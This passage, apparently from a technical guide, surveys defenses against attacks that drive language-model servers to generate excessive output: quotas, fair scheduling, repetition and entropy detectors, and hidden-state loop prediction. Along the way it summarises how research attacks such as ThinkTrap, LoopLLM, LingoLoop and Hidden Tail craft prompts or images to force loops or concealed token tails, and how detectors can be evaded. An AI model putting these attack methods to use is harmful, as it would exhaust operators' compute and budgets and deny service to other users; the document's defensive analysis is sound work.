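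Another Bedrock endpoint stops generation as soon as the output quota runs out, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*. This keeps the account from going over its quota, but it can cut off legitimate answers in progress. The response includes a reason for the cutoff, which the caller's software should check as it would for an output cap.

### Fair scheduling with the Virtual Token Counter

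A quota sets the same limit whether the server is busy or idle. A fair scheduler instead chooses which account's request to run next based on how much work the server has already done for each. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter.

The scheduler keeps a counter for each account. When it admits a request, it adds the number of prompt tokens multiplied by a weight, w_p, to the account's counter. After each decoding step, it adds a second weight, w_q, for each new output token. Whenever the server has room for another request, the scheduler admits the oldest one from the account with the lowest counter. Because the counters rise during generation, the scheduler doesn't need output lengths in advance.

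In their experiments, Sheng and colleagues set w_p to 1 and w_q to 2, because output tokens take more resources to produce. A request with a 100-token prompt and a 400-token answer then adds 900 to the counter, while an attack with the same prompt and a 4,096-token answer adds 8,292. If an attacker and an ordinary user both have requests waiting, the server will admit about nine of the user's requests for each of the attacker's.

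An account that has been idle for a day would have a very low counter and could monopolize the server when it returns. The scheduler prevents this by raising the account's counter to at least the lowest counter among accounts with waiting requests. Accounts therefore can't save up unused service, whereas a token bucket lets an account save up to B tokens for a burst.

The scheduler guarantees that accounts receive nearly equal service over any period in which they always have requests waiting. If W_f and W_g are the weighted tokens that accounts f and g receive, then

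|W_f − W_g| ≤ 2 max(w_p L, w_q M),

where L is the longest permitted prompt and M is the most tokens that the running requests can hold in memory. The bound doesn't grow with time. In the main experiments, M was 10,000, so two such accounts could never differ by more than 40,000 weighted tokens, or 20,000 output tokens.

The guarantee is weaker on larger servers because M is larger. On the eight-chip server, M is about 1.6 million, so the bound is about 3.2 million output tokens. The worst case occurs when an attacker fills an idle server's memory with long requests just before other users arrive. Those users must wait for memory because the scheduler never interrupts a running request. Sheng and colleagues note that limiting each account's share of memory would tighten the bound but could leave part of the server unused.

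They compared their scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter, with request limits by replaying traffic from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. The test ran a 7-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia A10G chip, with traffic from 27 clients, a few of which sent most of the requests. The Virtual Token Counter processed 779 tokens a second, and only clients that exceeded their share saw large increases in delay. A limit of five requests a minute per client also kept delays low, but throughput fell to 340 tokens a second because the server rejected requests it had capacity to process. Raising the limit to 30 brought throughput back to 747 tokens a second, but delays grew for every client.

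A fair scheduler protects other users' waiting times but doesn't limit how much the operator spends, because it gives spare capacity to whoever asks for it. That may be acceptable on hardware the operator already owns, where idle capacity earns nothing. A company that buys tokens from another provider pays for every one, so it also needs quotas.

The choice of weights also affects how well the scheduler works. *Equinox* (2025) argues that equal token counts can consume very different amounts of computing resources, and proposes separate counters for users' experience and resource use. Measurements by Sheng and colleagues support the concern. They fitted a formula for the processing time of a request with p prompt tokens and q output tokens:

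2.1p + q + 0.04pq + 0.032q² + 11.46.

For a 100-token prompt, this formula counts a 1,000-token answer as about 36 times as much work as a 100-token answer. The simple weights of 1 and 2 give a ratio of only seven, so they underestimate the work that long answers take. The scheduler can use the fitted formula instead, though an operator would have to refit it for each combination of model and hardware.

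### Tests against ThinkTrap

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested output caps, a repetition detector and a scheduler as defenses against an attack designed to stay within request limits. The attack software sends short prompts to the target model and uses the length of each answer to choose the next prompts. To keep the search manageable, it adjusts 20 numbers and converts them into a 20-token prompt, instead of searching through every combination of words.

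The attack made each of the eight models tested produce more than 4,000 tokens, after searches that used between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. A search cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1 and 44 cents for an OpenAI reasoning model. Many quotas would allow a search of this size. But prompts made for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model usually produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models, although they often worked on models fine-tuned on the same data.

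In the first defense test, Li and colleagues ran that 8-billion-parameter model on four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards and sent it 10 attack prompts a minute. With a cap of 32,768 tokens, memory use on the busiest card rose from under 4 GB to 8 GB after 80 prompts, and many requests then failed or timed out. Lower caps gave these results:

| Output cap (tokens) | Most output the attack could request per second | Result |
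|---|---|---|
| 128 | 21 tokens | Service stayed stable |
| 256 | 43 tokens | Responses slowed significantly |
| 1,024 | 171 tokens | Almost the same as with no cap |

Li and colleagues conclude that capping output can't stop the attack without making the service much less useful. But the middle column suggests that their server was unusually slow. Ten 256-token answers a minute come to only 43 tokens a second. Sheng and colleagues ran a model of similar size on a single A10G chip and processed 779 tokens a second, of which roughly 500 were output. The same attack would have taken up less than a tenth of that chip's output.

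The hardware and software probably both contributed. The RTX 2080 Ti is a consumer card from 2018. Li and colleagues ran the model with Transformers, a general-purpose library, whereas Sheng and colleagues used software built to serve many requests together. Once demand exceeds capacity, the queue keeps growing, which would explain why a cap of 1,024 worked little better than none. The test therefore shows that a cap has to suit the server's capacity, and a cap of 1,024 might still work on a faster server.

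Li and colleagues didn't test a token quota in this experiment. A quota of 1,280 output tokens a minute would have limited an account to the same load as the 128-token cap, while still allowing an occasional 1,000-token answer.

The second test used a much stronger server, with eight Huawei Ascend 910B processors and a 70-billion-parameter model. The server normally handled requests in the order they arrived. At 10 attack prompts a minute, a detector that looked for repeated sequences of four tokens helped only slightly. The service still collapsed after several tens of prompts. The attack's output repeated ideas more than exact wording, so the detector missed much of it. Checking every answer also reduced throughput from the start.

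The scheduler worked much better. It was based on the Virtual Token Counter but made each request give way to others after a turn of 1,024 tokens. This kept the service running when a single user attacked it, but considerably slowed legitimate requests with long answers, such as mathematical problems. Li and colleagues also warn that several simultaneous attackers could still congest the queue and delay everyone else.

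The paper describes the scheduler in two incompatible ways. In the description of the method, the scheduler pauses a request after 1,024 tokens, saves its state and puts it back in the queue. In the discussion of the results, the server terminates generation at the limit and frees the resources. Li, Wang and colleagues' *ThinkTrap* slides (2026) describe time slices, which fit pausing better than termination.

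If the scheduler terminates requests after 1,024 tokens, it is just an output cap, and a 16,384-token report will never finish. If it pauses them, the report finishes after 16 turns. At 14 tokens a second, those turns take about 20 minutes, and waiting one turn between each pair would add another 18. Pausing also means that an attacker can eventually get all the output they requested. The server has to either store the paused caches, which take at least 320 MiB each for a model like the 70-billion-parameter one described earlier, or discard and recompute them.

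### Attacks from many accounts

Per-account limits are much less effective if the attacker can open more accounts. Fair scheduling has the same weakness because it gives each account an equal share of the capacity. On a server with 25 legitimate users, an attacker with 250 accounts can take about 91 percent of the capacity when every account has requests waiting.

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith et al., 2026) measured this problem in a simulation of the image-classification system mentioned earlier, in which small devices pass difficult inputs to a shared cloud model. The attacker alters images so that the small model on the device becomes uncertain and sends almost all of them to the cloud. The cloud model can process about 36.5 images a second, and the attack pushes demand up to that limit.

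The Bounded Escalation defense gives each account a token bucket, in which one permit covers one image sent to the cloud. It also reserves half the places in the queue for authenticated users, whose identity the service has verified, and processes their images first. An optional global bucket limits how many images all unauthenticated users can send in total. When the service rejects an image, the user gets the small model's answer, which is less accurate on average.

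Each account's bucket holds 5 permits and refills at 0.69 a second. When 25 attacking accounts each send one image a second to the cloud, they exceed that rate and the buckets restrain them. If the attacker spreads the same traffic over 250 accounts, each sends only one image every 10 seconds and the limits have almost no effect. The results for the 250-account attack were:

| Defense | Delay for authenticated users (ms) | Delay for all legitimate users (ms) | Legitimate unauthenticated requests rejected |
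|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 | 1,738 | 0.8% |
| Per-account buckets only | 1,730 | 1,729 | 1.8% |
| Priority for authenticated users only | 77 | 5,262 | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation without the global bucket | 77 | 1,600 | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with the global bucket | 72 | 85 | 52.1% |

The delays are 99th percentiles, so 99 percent of accepted requests took less time; rejected requests are not counted. Adding the global bucket cut the delay for all legitimate users from 1.6 seconds to 85 milliseconds but raised the rejection rate for unauthenticated users from 2.8 to 52.1 percent. Gu and colleagues estimate that the rejections lowered accuracy for legitimate users from 89.7 percent with no defense to 85.5 percent.

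The rejection rate is high because the global bucket refills at about 15 images a second, while the attackers send 25 and legitimate unauthenticated users send about 6. The bucket treats both groups' images the same, so it accepts about 15 of every 31. If the attackers doubled their traffic to 50 images a second, it would accept only about 15 of every 56, and the rejection rate would rise to about 73 percent. When Gu and colleagues raised the refill rate to 32 a second, the service rejected only about 3 percent of these requests, but the delay returned to about 1.5 seconds.

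Gu and colleagues tested attacks with up to 2,500 accounts, attacks at rates just below and above the per-account limit, and short bursts. In all these tests, the 99th-percentile delay for authenticated users stayed below 90 milliseconds. However, the researchers assumed that the attacker couldn't use stolen credentials.

A text service would need to make some changes to this design. Gu and colleagues could count requests because every image takes the cloud model about the same amount of computation, but a global budget for text has to count tokens. A rejected text request also has no fallback answer unless the operator runs a smaller model to provide one. Without that model, a rejection rate of 52 percent means that about half of these users' requests get no answer.

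Requiring payment or verification before granting a normal quota helps to deter attackers from opening extra accounts, and an operator can also keep new accounts on a lower quota. Anthropic may start new organizations below its standard limits until they build up a usage history, partly to prevent fraud and abuse. A fair scheduler can also treat all unverified accounts as a single client, so that opening more of them doesn't increase their combined share, but legitimate new users then have to share that allowance with the attacker. An attacker could also open new accounts to try to evade the per-user scores in PD3F, a defense described later.

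### Heavy users, shared accounts and unexpected bills

A translator who produces five 21,600-token documents in an afternoon uses as many output tokens as 270 average answers. A quota based on the typical user would stop this work. Operators can set a short-term limit to protect the server from bursts and a daily or monthly limit to control total cost. Paying customers can have a much higher long-term limit while the short-term one still spreads out their requests. Non-urgent work can go through a batch service, and Anthropic exempts batch requests from its ramp limits.

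Priority tiers can give heavy users more service when the server is busy. Sheng and colleagues extended the Virtual Token Counter by dividing the usage counted against each account by a weight, so an account with a weight of 2 receives twice the service of one with a weight of 1. In a test with four overloaded clients weighted from 1 to 4, the service each received closely matched those ratios. An attacker who obtains a high-priority account gets the same advantage, so the operator should not grant high priority just because an account has used many tokens.

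Shared accounts make it hard to limit one person without affecting others. *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* explains that OpenAI's rate limits can apply to a whole organization or project rather than to individual users. If an attacker uses up the limit through a company's public chatbot, employees whose tools share that limit may lose access too. Anthropic lets customers divide an account into workspaces with lower limits. In its example, an organization with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others.

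These divisions don't separate one chatbot visitor from another because the model provider sees only the company's account, so the company has to keep its own quota for each visitor. If visitors don't sign in, it can track them by network address or browser session, but many people may share one address and an attacker can obtain several. A global limit for anonymous visitors then caps their combined use, with the same risk of rejecting legitimate users that Gu and colleagues measured.

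Spending limits protect the company from an unlimited bill, but an attacker who uses up the limit can cause an outage. Anthropic's lowest standard tier has a monthly cap of $500. When an organization reaches it, access stops until the start of the next month unless Anthropic approves a higher limit. At Claude Opus 5.5's list price, about 195 answers of 128,000 tokens would use up the $500. At 400,000 output tokens a minute, an attacker could do this in just over an hour. If the company had capped answers at 4,096 tokens, the attacker would need about 6,100 requests.

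Customers can set their own spending limits below the provider's. A company could give its public chatbot a small, separate budget so that an attack on it leaves money for internal tools. The company should also set alerts well below the limit, because restoring service may take time. OpenAI warns that changes to enforced spending limits can take time to apply. OpenAI's *Rate limits* also distinguishes the monthly usage limit that OpenAI approves from the spending limits that customers configure, so raising one doesn't necessarily raise the other.

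Customers who unknowingly submit a planted image or document may dispute the lost quota and the charges. To help settle these disputes, the operator can record which uploaded files and retrieved documents accompanied each unusually long answer. If the operator finds a planted file through these records, it can block the file, restore the customers' lost quota and consider refunding the charges.

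## Detecting repetitive output during generation

Output caps and quotas only count tokens, so they treat a useful 4,000-token answer the same as one sentence repeated for 4,000 tokens. A repetition detector examines the output during generation, so the server can stop a loop thousands of tokens before the cap. The simplest detectors only compare tokens, which takes almost no computing power. Others measure how predictable the text is. The detectors that need the most computation examine the model's internal activations, the values its layers compute for each token.

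### Exact repeats and n-gram counts

The rule that needs the least computation looks for a span of tokens that repeats exactly. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) flags an output if it ends with a span of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row. The paper applies this rule to finished outputs, but a server can also apply it during generation. For each span length p, the server counts how many tokens in a row have matched the token p places earlier. When the count reaches 2p, the last 3p tokens are three copies of the same span. This takes 36 comparisons per generated token and flags a loop after 15 to 120 tokens of repetition.

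An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. An n-gram detector calculates what share of the n-grams in a sliding window, such as the last 200 tokens, repeat earlier ones. It flags the output if that share exceeds a threshold.

Suppose each word is one token and a model writes "OK then let me check this again let me check this again let me check this again". At the last word, each of the last ten tokens matches the token five places earlier, so the exact-repeat rule flags a loop. The 17 tokens contain 14 four-token sequences, of which only seven are different. The table compares this output with one that has a single changed word in the last copy:

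| Last five tokens | Exact-repeat rule | Different four-token sequences | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| let me check this again | Loop | 7 of 14 | 50% |
| let me check that again | No loop | 9 of 14 | 36% |

The n-gram count has a clearer advantage on longer passages. If a 30-token passage keeps recurring with one token changed each time, the exact-repeat rule never flags it, but about 74 percent of the four-token sequences in a 200-token window are repeats. *Breaking the Loop* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports loops of this kind, including one in which a nonsense prompt made Llama 2 repeatedly explain how to create a database table, changing only the table's name.

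A model can also repeat the same list item while the numbering continues. When Lazaridis and colleagues asked a small Gemma 4 model for the 88 constellations, it got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for every remaining entry. To catch this, they added a rule that flags four consecutive lines that are identical apart from list numbers, capitalization and extra spaces.

People then labeled 81 outputs without seeing the detector's results. The two rules together caught 36 of the 44 repetitive outputs and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 37. The eight misses contained repeated blocks that were longer than 40 tokens or varied from copy to copy. Four of the five false alarms came from lines that were empty once the software removed their formatting, which is easy to fix. The sample deliberately included many suspected loops, so these rates don't apply to ordinary traffic.

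Different detection rules can give very different results. On the same 81 outputs, a detector from Antidoom, a training method for reducing loops, raised one false alarm but missed 18 repetitive outputs. On another 400 outputs, from a Qwen model, Antidoom's detector flagged 181 and the rules of Lazaridis and colleagues flagged 74. Operators should therefore test a rule on their own traffic before using it to stop answers.

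### Compression and entropy

A compression program shortens text by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones. A few thousand characters of English prose typically shrink to about half their size, while one sentence repeated to the same length shrinks to a few percent. Every few hundred tokens, the server can compress a window of the most recent text and flag it if the result is unusually small. This method can find repeated blocks of any length that fits in the window, including those too long for the exact-repeat rule. It can also wrongly flag program code, tables and structured data, because they compress well too.

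Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If p_j is the probability of token j, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_j log p_j.

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when one token has a probability of 1. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that entropy fell sharply towards zero when two open reasoning models entered loops, whereas it kept fluctuating during normal reasoning. A detector can stop generation when entropy stays below a threshold for a set number of tokens.

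In *LoopLLM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured average entropy under several attacks. It was 0.278 for normal requests, 0.082 for an attack that makes the model repeat a single token and 0.147 for one that makes it repeat a phrase. Two older attacks, which delay the end token without causing loops, averaged 0.263 and 0.285, so an entropy detector would probably miss them. These are averages, and the paper gives no false-positive rate for a detector based on them. Legitimate output can also have low entropy, for example when a model copies out a supplied document and can be nearly certain of each next word.

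Calculating entropy takes little computation, although Li and colleagues warn that tracking it adds a substantial amount. The server already calculates the probabilities to choose a token. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the entropy formula then requires one sum of 128,000 terms, compared with roughly 8 billion multiplications to run an 8-billion-parameter model for one token. The larger obstacle may be adding the calculation to serving software that is already heavily optimized.

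### RecurrentDetector

Yu and colleagues' RecurrentDetector looks for repetition in the model's internal activations. Each layer contains thousands of units, called neurons, that are either active or inactive for a given token. The detector measures the similarity of two tokens as the share of neurons in the same state. In a loop, a token's closest match elsewhere in the output is typically more than 95 percent similar, compared with about 85 percent in ordinary text. A small neural network uses these closest-match values to classify the output as looping or not.

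The detector first checks the output at 400 tokens, then again after every new token. Yu and colleagues chose 400 because 78 percent of responses in ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, are no longer than that. The detector can therefore prevent at most 80 percent of an attack's output when the output cap is 2,000 tokens, and at most almost 99 percent when the cap is 32,768. Yu and colleagues don't report how long after a loop starts the detector usually flags it.

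To collect loops for training, the researchers wrote a program that combined and altered nonsense prompts of eight tokens, keeping those that gave the longest and most repetitive output. It needed an average of 163 attempts to find a prompt that drove Llama 3 to a 2,000-token limit, and 1,137 for GPT-4o. The detector's dataset contained 3,400 prompts for six open models. Of these, 1,200 caused loops, 1,200 came from failed attempts to cause them and 1,000 came from ShareGPT. The researchers trained the detector on 80 percent of the data and tested it on the rest:

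| Model | Loops detected | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.0% | 2.7% | 89.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.0% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.6% | 5.2% | 93.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 100.0% | 2.3% | 98.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 97.1% | 3.8% | 96.6% |
| Average | 82.9% | 2.6% | 95.2% |

The paper's summary gives an accuracy of 95.24 percent and an F1 score of 0.87, which combines the share of loops detected with the share of flags that are correct. Accuracy is misleading here. On Llama 2 13B, the detector missed half the loops but still scored 95.2 percent accuracy, because most outputs in that test were not loops. The detection and false-positive rates for an operator's own model are more useful.

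Each check took 0.36 milliseconds on average. Yu and colleagues compare this with the 14 to 25 milliseconds that GPT-4o takes per token, which would make the added delay less than 3 percent. The server also needs memory to store the activation pattern of every token the detector compares. In Llama 3 8B, a pattern covers about 459,000 neurons and takes 56 KiB per token at one bit per neuron, compared with 128 KiB per token for the model's KV cache. On a server short of memory, the detector could add to the problem it is supposed to relieve, unless it compares only recent tokens.

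Only someone who runs the model can use this method, because commercial APIs don't give customers access to activations. All six test models are several generations old. Yu and colleagues found that the method worked better on newer models, for example on Llama 3 than on Llama 2, but an operator would have to train and test a detector for each model it serves.

### Predicting a loop before it starts

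Duan and colleagues tried to predict loops before any text repeats. They studied reasoning models, which sometimes keep returning to the same failed idea in different words before they repeat whole sentences. At this stage, words such as "But" and "Wait" become unusually common, and the model's hidden states (the vectors passed between layers) begin to resemble those found in a loop.

Their method averages the final layer's hidden states over each sentence i to get a vector, h_i. A linear classifier turns it into a score:

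x_i = w·h_i + b,

where w and b are learned from examples. A higher score means the sentence looks more like part of a loop. Because single sentences often give misleading scores, the method adds them up using a technique called cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − r).

Here r is the average score of normal text. Ordinary sentences keep the sum near zero, and a run of suspicious ones makes it grow. The system gives a warning when the sum stays above a threshold for three to five consecutive sentences, depending on the model.

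The researchers tested this on LoopBench, their collection of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, including long division to hundreds of digits, logic puzzles and route planning. For each of eight models, they used 50 non-looping outputs to set the threshold, then tested on at least 50 looping and 50 non-looping ones. The method detected 64 to 76 percent of loops in advance, with a false-positive rate of 24 to 34 percent. Successful detections came about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the loop, on average. Acting on the first suspicious sentence raised the detection rate to 72 to 86 percent and the false-positive rate to 40 to 62 percent.

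Early warnings are false too often for a server to stop answers because of them. Stopping before a loop begins would also save little, since 1,900 tokens cost about 4 cents at Claude Opus 5.5's price. Loops are much easier to recognize once they have begun. In the same study, simple classifiers separated looping from normal hidden states with at least 99 percent accuracy in two models. Early prediction might be more useful for deciding which requests to watch closely. Early prediction doesn't cover loops of digits, which Duan and colleagues left out because calculations often require repetition.

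### Attacks that cause loops

LoopLLM adds 30 tokens to the end of an ordinary request. These tokens are initially a short pattern repeated several times. The attack then replaces them one at a time, choosing changes that make the model more likely to write the pattern in its answer. Once the answer contains a few copies, each copy makes the next more likely. One version of the attack uses a single asterisk as the pattern, and another uses five different symbols.

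Li and colleagues tested both against a detector that stops generation when the same token appears too many times in a row. They counted a prompt as successful if more than one in eight of its runs reached the limit of 1,024 tokens:

| Model and pattern | Success without detector | Success with detector | Average length without detector | Average length with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, single token | 93% | 14% | 981 | 439 |
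| Llama 3 8B, five-token phrase | 79% | 76% | 887 | 872 |
| Llama 2 7B, single token | 92% | 17% | 988 | 489 |
| Llama 2 7B, five-token phrase | 75% | 74% | 853 | 846 |

The detector failed against phrases because it looked only for runs of one token. The exact-repeat rule would flag a five-token phrase after three copies, as long as the tokens stay in the same order. The order may change, because the attack's optimization rewards any of the five tokens at any position. If the order were random, even a count of four-token sequences would find few repeats, but the server could still detect that the last 200 tokens contained only five different ones. Several rules that take little compute are therefore worth running together.

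The attack also works on models whose weights the attacker can't see. Li and colleagues used two Llama 3 models to create prompts, then sent them to commercial services with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The prompts succeeded 43 percent of the time on DeepSeek-V3 and 37 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*LingoLoop Attack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attack that uses images. Models are much more likely to end an answer after a punctuation mark than after an adjective, so the attack alters images to suppress the end token mainly at the points where the model would otherwise stop. The alterations also shrink the model's hidden states, which makes the output less varied and leads to loops. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, captions by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model grew from 67 to 1,020 tokens on average. A larger Qwen model averaged 798 tokens and InternVL3 averaged 554,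 so the attack doesn't always reach the cap.

Repetition penalties, which make recently used tokens less likely, didn't stop LingoLoop. Fu and colleagues report that the attack also withstood monitoring of the model's internal states. This result is a reason for caution about RecurrentDetector, which Yu and colleagues trained only on loops from nonsense text prompts. An operator of a vision-language model should include images that cause loops in the detector's training and test data.

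Other attacks, such as ThinkTrap, produce long output with few exact repeats, so detectors that compare wording miss much of it. An attacker who knows the detector can also design an attack whose output avoids it.

### Hidden Tail and invisible tokens

A model's vocabulary includes special tokens that mark structure, such as the start of a user's turn or the position of an object in an image. Serving software normally removes these tokens before it displays an answer. *Hidden Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to conceal an attack. Its altered images make a model give a normal answer and then repeat one special token until it reaches the output limit, so the user sees a good answer and a long delay.

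The researchers altered ten photographs for each of three open models and tested each image with 20 questions that they hadn't used to create it. The cap was 2,048 tokens:

| Model | Normal output (tokens) | Output under attack | Visible part under attack | Answers that reached the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 80 | 1,543 | 160 | 72% |
| MiMo-VL 7B | 324 | 1,831 | 468 | 84% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 212 | 1,495 | 298 | 68% |

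Response time on Qwen2.5-VL rose from 2.7 to 49 seconds, while an AI grader rated the visible answers as highly as normal ones. Images made for Qwen2.5-VL had little effect on other models, so an attacker has to target a specific model.

A detector has to check the raw tokens before the software removes any of them. If it checked only the displayed text, it would cover about 160 ordinary tokens from Qwen2.5-VL and miss the rest. With the raw tokens, the exact-repeat rule would flag the tail after its first 15 tokens, because 15 identical tokens count as three copies of a five-token span.

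A company that uses another firm's model usually can't see the raw tokens, but it can compare the number of output tokens on its bill with the length of the visible text. For the average attack on Qwen2.5-VL, the bill would list almost ten times as many tokens as the user sees. With a reasoning model, the company has to subtract the reasoning tokens first. This comparison reveals the attack only after the company has been charged. If the model streams its answer, the company can instead close the connection when no new text has appeared for a while, although a reasoning model may pause for legitimate reasons.

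The operator could also block special tokens that answers never need by setting their logits to minus infinity at every step. Blocking only the token from the main experiment would not be enough, because Zhang and colleagues tried seven special tokens on Qwen2.5-VL and each made 70 to 89 percent of answers reach the cap. Six of these tokens mark objects and their positions in images. A captioning service can block them all, but a service that locates objects needs them.

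Even blocking every unused special token might not stop the output, because the image also makes the end token less likely. The model might instead fill the remaining space with visible text, which would make the attack easier to notice but could still use a lot of compute. A better rule is to end the answer as soon as an unused special token appears. Hidden Tail produces the normal answer first, so the user would lose nothing, and on Qwen2.5-VL this rule would cut the output by about 90 percent.

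An attacker might respond by training an image to make the model produce spaces, line breaks or invisible characters from the ordinary vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. A server can't block such tokens without damaging normal answers, so it still needs a repetition detector that checks the raw tokens.

### Legitimate repetition

Many correct answers contain repetition. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats the digits 142857 forever. If each digit is one token, the exact-repeat rule would stop the answer after 18 decimal places. One LoopBench problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. Duan and colleagues count digits that repeat for more than 500 tokens as a loop, so this correct answer could count as a failure under their definition.

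The rule about identical lines can wrongly flag lists. In an answer key for 50 true-or-false questions, the rule ignores the question numbers and compares only the answers. If the answers are random, about 98 percent of such keys contain four identical answers in a row, which would trigger the rule.

Tables often have rows of zeros or empty cells, and the line under the header may repeat the same few symbols for each column. Program code can contain long arrays of identical values or a series of nearly identical tests. Song lyrics may repeat a line several times in a row. A chorus separated by verses wouldn't trigger the exact-repeat rule, but it could raise the n-gram or compression score if the window is long enough. Users sometimes ask for repetition directly, such as 100 copies of a sentence for a handwriting exercise.

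False positives are more likely when a detector runs during generation than when it is tested on finished text. Lazaridis and colleagues checked for an exact repeat only at the end of each output. A live detector checks after every token, so a short repetitive passage in the middle of a long report can trigger it.

An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring more copies before it stops the answer. Duan and colleagues waited for 20 copies of a numerical pattern but only three of a sentence before intervening. A threshold of 20 would still cut off the 700 zeros, so a service that performs long calculations may need to exempt digits and rely on its output cap. The server can also use different thresholds inside code blocks and tables, or allow a repeated passage if the user asked for it. A direct attacker can use such exceptions to get around the detector by asking for repetition. The exceptions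 are less useful to someone who plants an image or document for others to submit, because the server can check whether the user wrote the request for repetition.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Attacks are usually rare compared with legitimate requests, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. A detector that catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate requests gives 950 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones. Only about 9 percent of its flags are correct. The table applies the same calculation to the two published detectors:

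| Detector | Attacks flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example (95% detection, 1% false positives) | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| RecurrentDetector, average of six models | 829 | 25,900 | 3.1% |
| Hidden-state prediction on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | 760 | 279,700 | 0.3% |

The last two rows are based on the assumptions that every attack causes a loop and that the papers' false-positive rates apply to ordinary traffic. The false-positive rate for hidden-state prediction is probably higher than most services would see, because Duan and colleagues measured it on problems chosen to cause loops.

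The example detector also saves little money when the output cap is low. If it stops each attack at 500 tokens under a cap of 4,096, it saves about 7 cents per attack at Claude Opus 5.5's list price, or $68 in total. It would also interrupt 9,990 legitimate answers, so the operator would save less than a cent per interrupted answer. With a cap of 32,768, the total saving rises to about $610. A detector that stops answers is therefore most useful where the cap has to be high or memory is scarce.

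Starting the checks later makes a much larger share of the flags correct. If the detector ignores every answer until it passes the 99th percentile of legitimate length, it examines only 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate answers. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, about 100 of them would be wrongly flagged. The detector would still catch 950 attacks if they all ran past that length, so about 90 percent of its flags would be correct. However, long answers may contain more tables and code than short ones, which could raise the false-positive rate. At a rate of 10 percent, only about 49 percent of flags would be correct. The operator also has to pay for the output each attack produces before checking begins.

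Alternatively, the server can let generation continue for another 200 tokens after the first flag and stop it only if the repetition persists. At the same price, the extra tokens cost less than half a cent per request, and waiting would avoid cutting off a table with a few identical rows. A flag alone is weak evidence against the account that sent the request, so it should not lead to suspension.

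### Loops without an attacker

Models also loop on ordinary requests, so some flags raised without an attack still correctly identify repetition. Lazaridis and colleagues tested four Gemma 4 models on list requests that they hadn't used to develop their repair. The unmodified models looped in 46 of 384 outputs, all from four prompts about television episodes, constellations and Pokémon. Requests for the US states and the chemical elements caused no loops. Looping seems to start when a model has to continue a list but can't recall the next item.

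Commercial models also looped, but less often. On LoopBench, Duan and colleagues found loops in 4.7 percent of outputs from Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning on, 5.3 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16.1 percent from ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6. None of the three looped on a set of competition mathematics problems or on 200 graduate-level questions. Newer models have replaced all three, and LoopBench contains problems chosen to cause loops, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current models loop in everyday use.

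Cutting off a true loop usually helps the user, who gets the answer sooner and pays for fewer tokens. In the constellation example, the rule about identical lines would stop the list at entry 51. The user would keep the 47 mostly correct entries and lose only further repeats of "Volans". As with an answer cut off at a cap, the application should mark the list as incomplete.

It isn't always necessary to stop generation when the output loops. With reasoning off, one Gemma 4 model produced looping lists in 9 of 48 outputs, but 47 of the 48 ended on their own, including at least eight of the nine with loops. Cutting those eight off would have saved little. A loop in the middle of a longer answer may also have useful text after it.

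Reasoning models may need more than a cutoff, because they often start looping before they have written any answer. When a loop appeared, Duan and colleagues inserted a sentence telling the model to conclude and answer. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model then finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 80 percent of sentence loops and 62 percent of numerical loops. Intervening at the early warning raised the figure for sentence loops to 88 percent. Finishing the reasoning doesn't mean that the model answered correctly.

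Some models get stuck without repeating themselves closely enough for a detector to flag the output. Given a longer output limit, the larger Gemma 4 models sometimes spent thousands of tokens correcting the title of one television episode, each time in different words. A Qwen model trained to avoid loops had a similar problem. Antidoom's detector flagged 181 of the model's outputs before training and none after, but on 113 of those 181 prompts the trained model still ran to the token limit.

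## Ending generation early without a fixed limit

Repetition detectors miss output that is long but varied, and a low output cap cuts off every answer that needs to be longer. Other methods try to make the model finish sooner without imposing one length limit on all requests. They range from changing how the server picks each token to asking the model for a short answer.

### What each method guarantees

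The table ranks four approaches from the strongest guarantee to the weakest:

| Method | Guarantee | How an attack can still produce long output |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced termination | The server stops whenever a set condition holds | The condition may never hold, unless it is a simple token count |
| Statistical stopping rule | Early stopping spoils no more than a chosen share of ordinary answers | Attacks differ from the requests used to set the rule |
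| Trained length control | None, though ordinary answers tend to be shorter | The prompt may be unlike anything in the training data |
| Instruction to be brief | None | The attack text can outweigh the instruction |

Enforced termination is strongest because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

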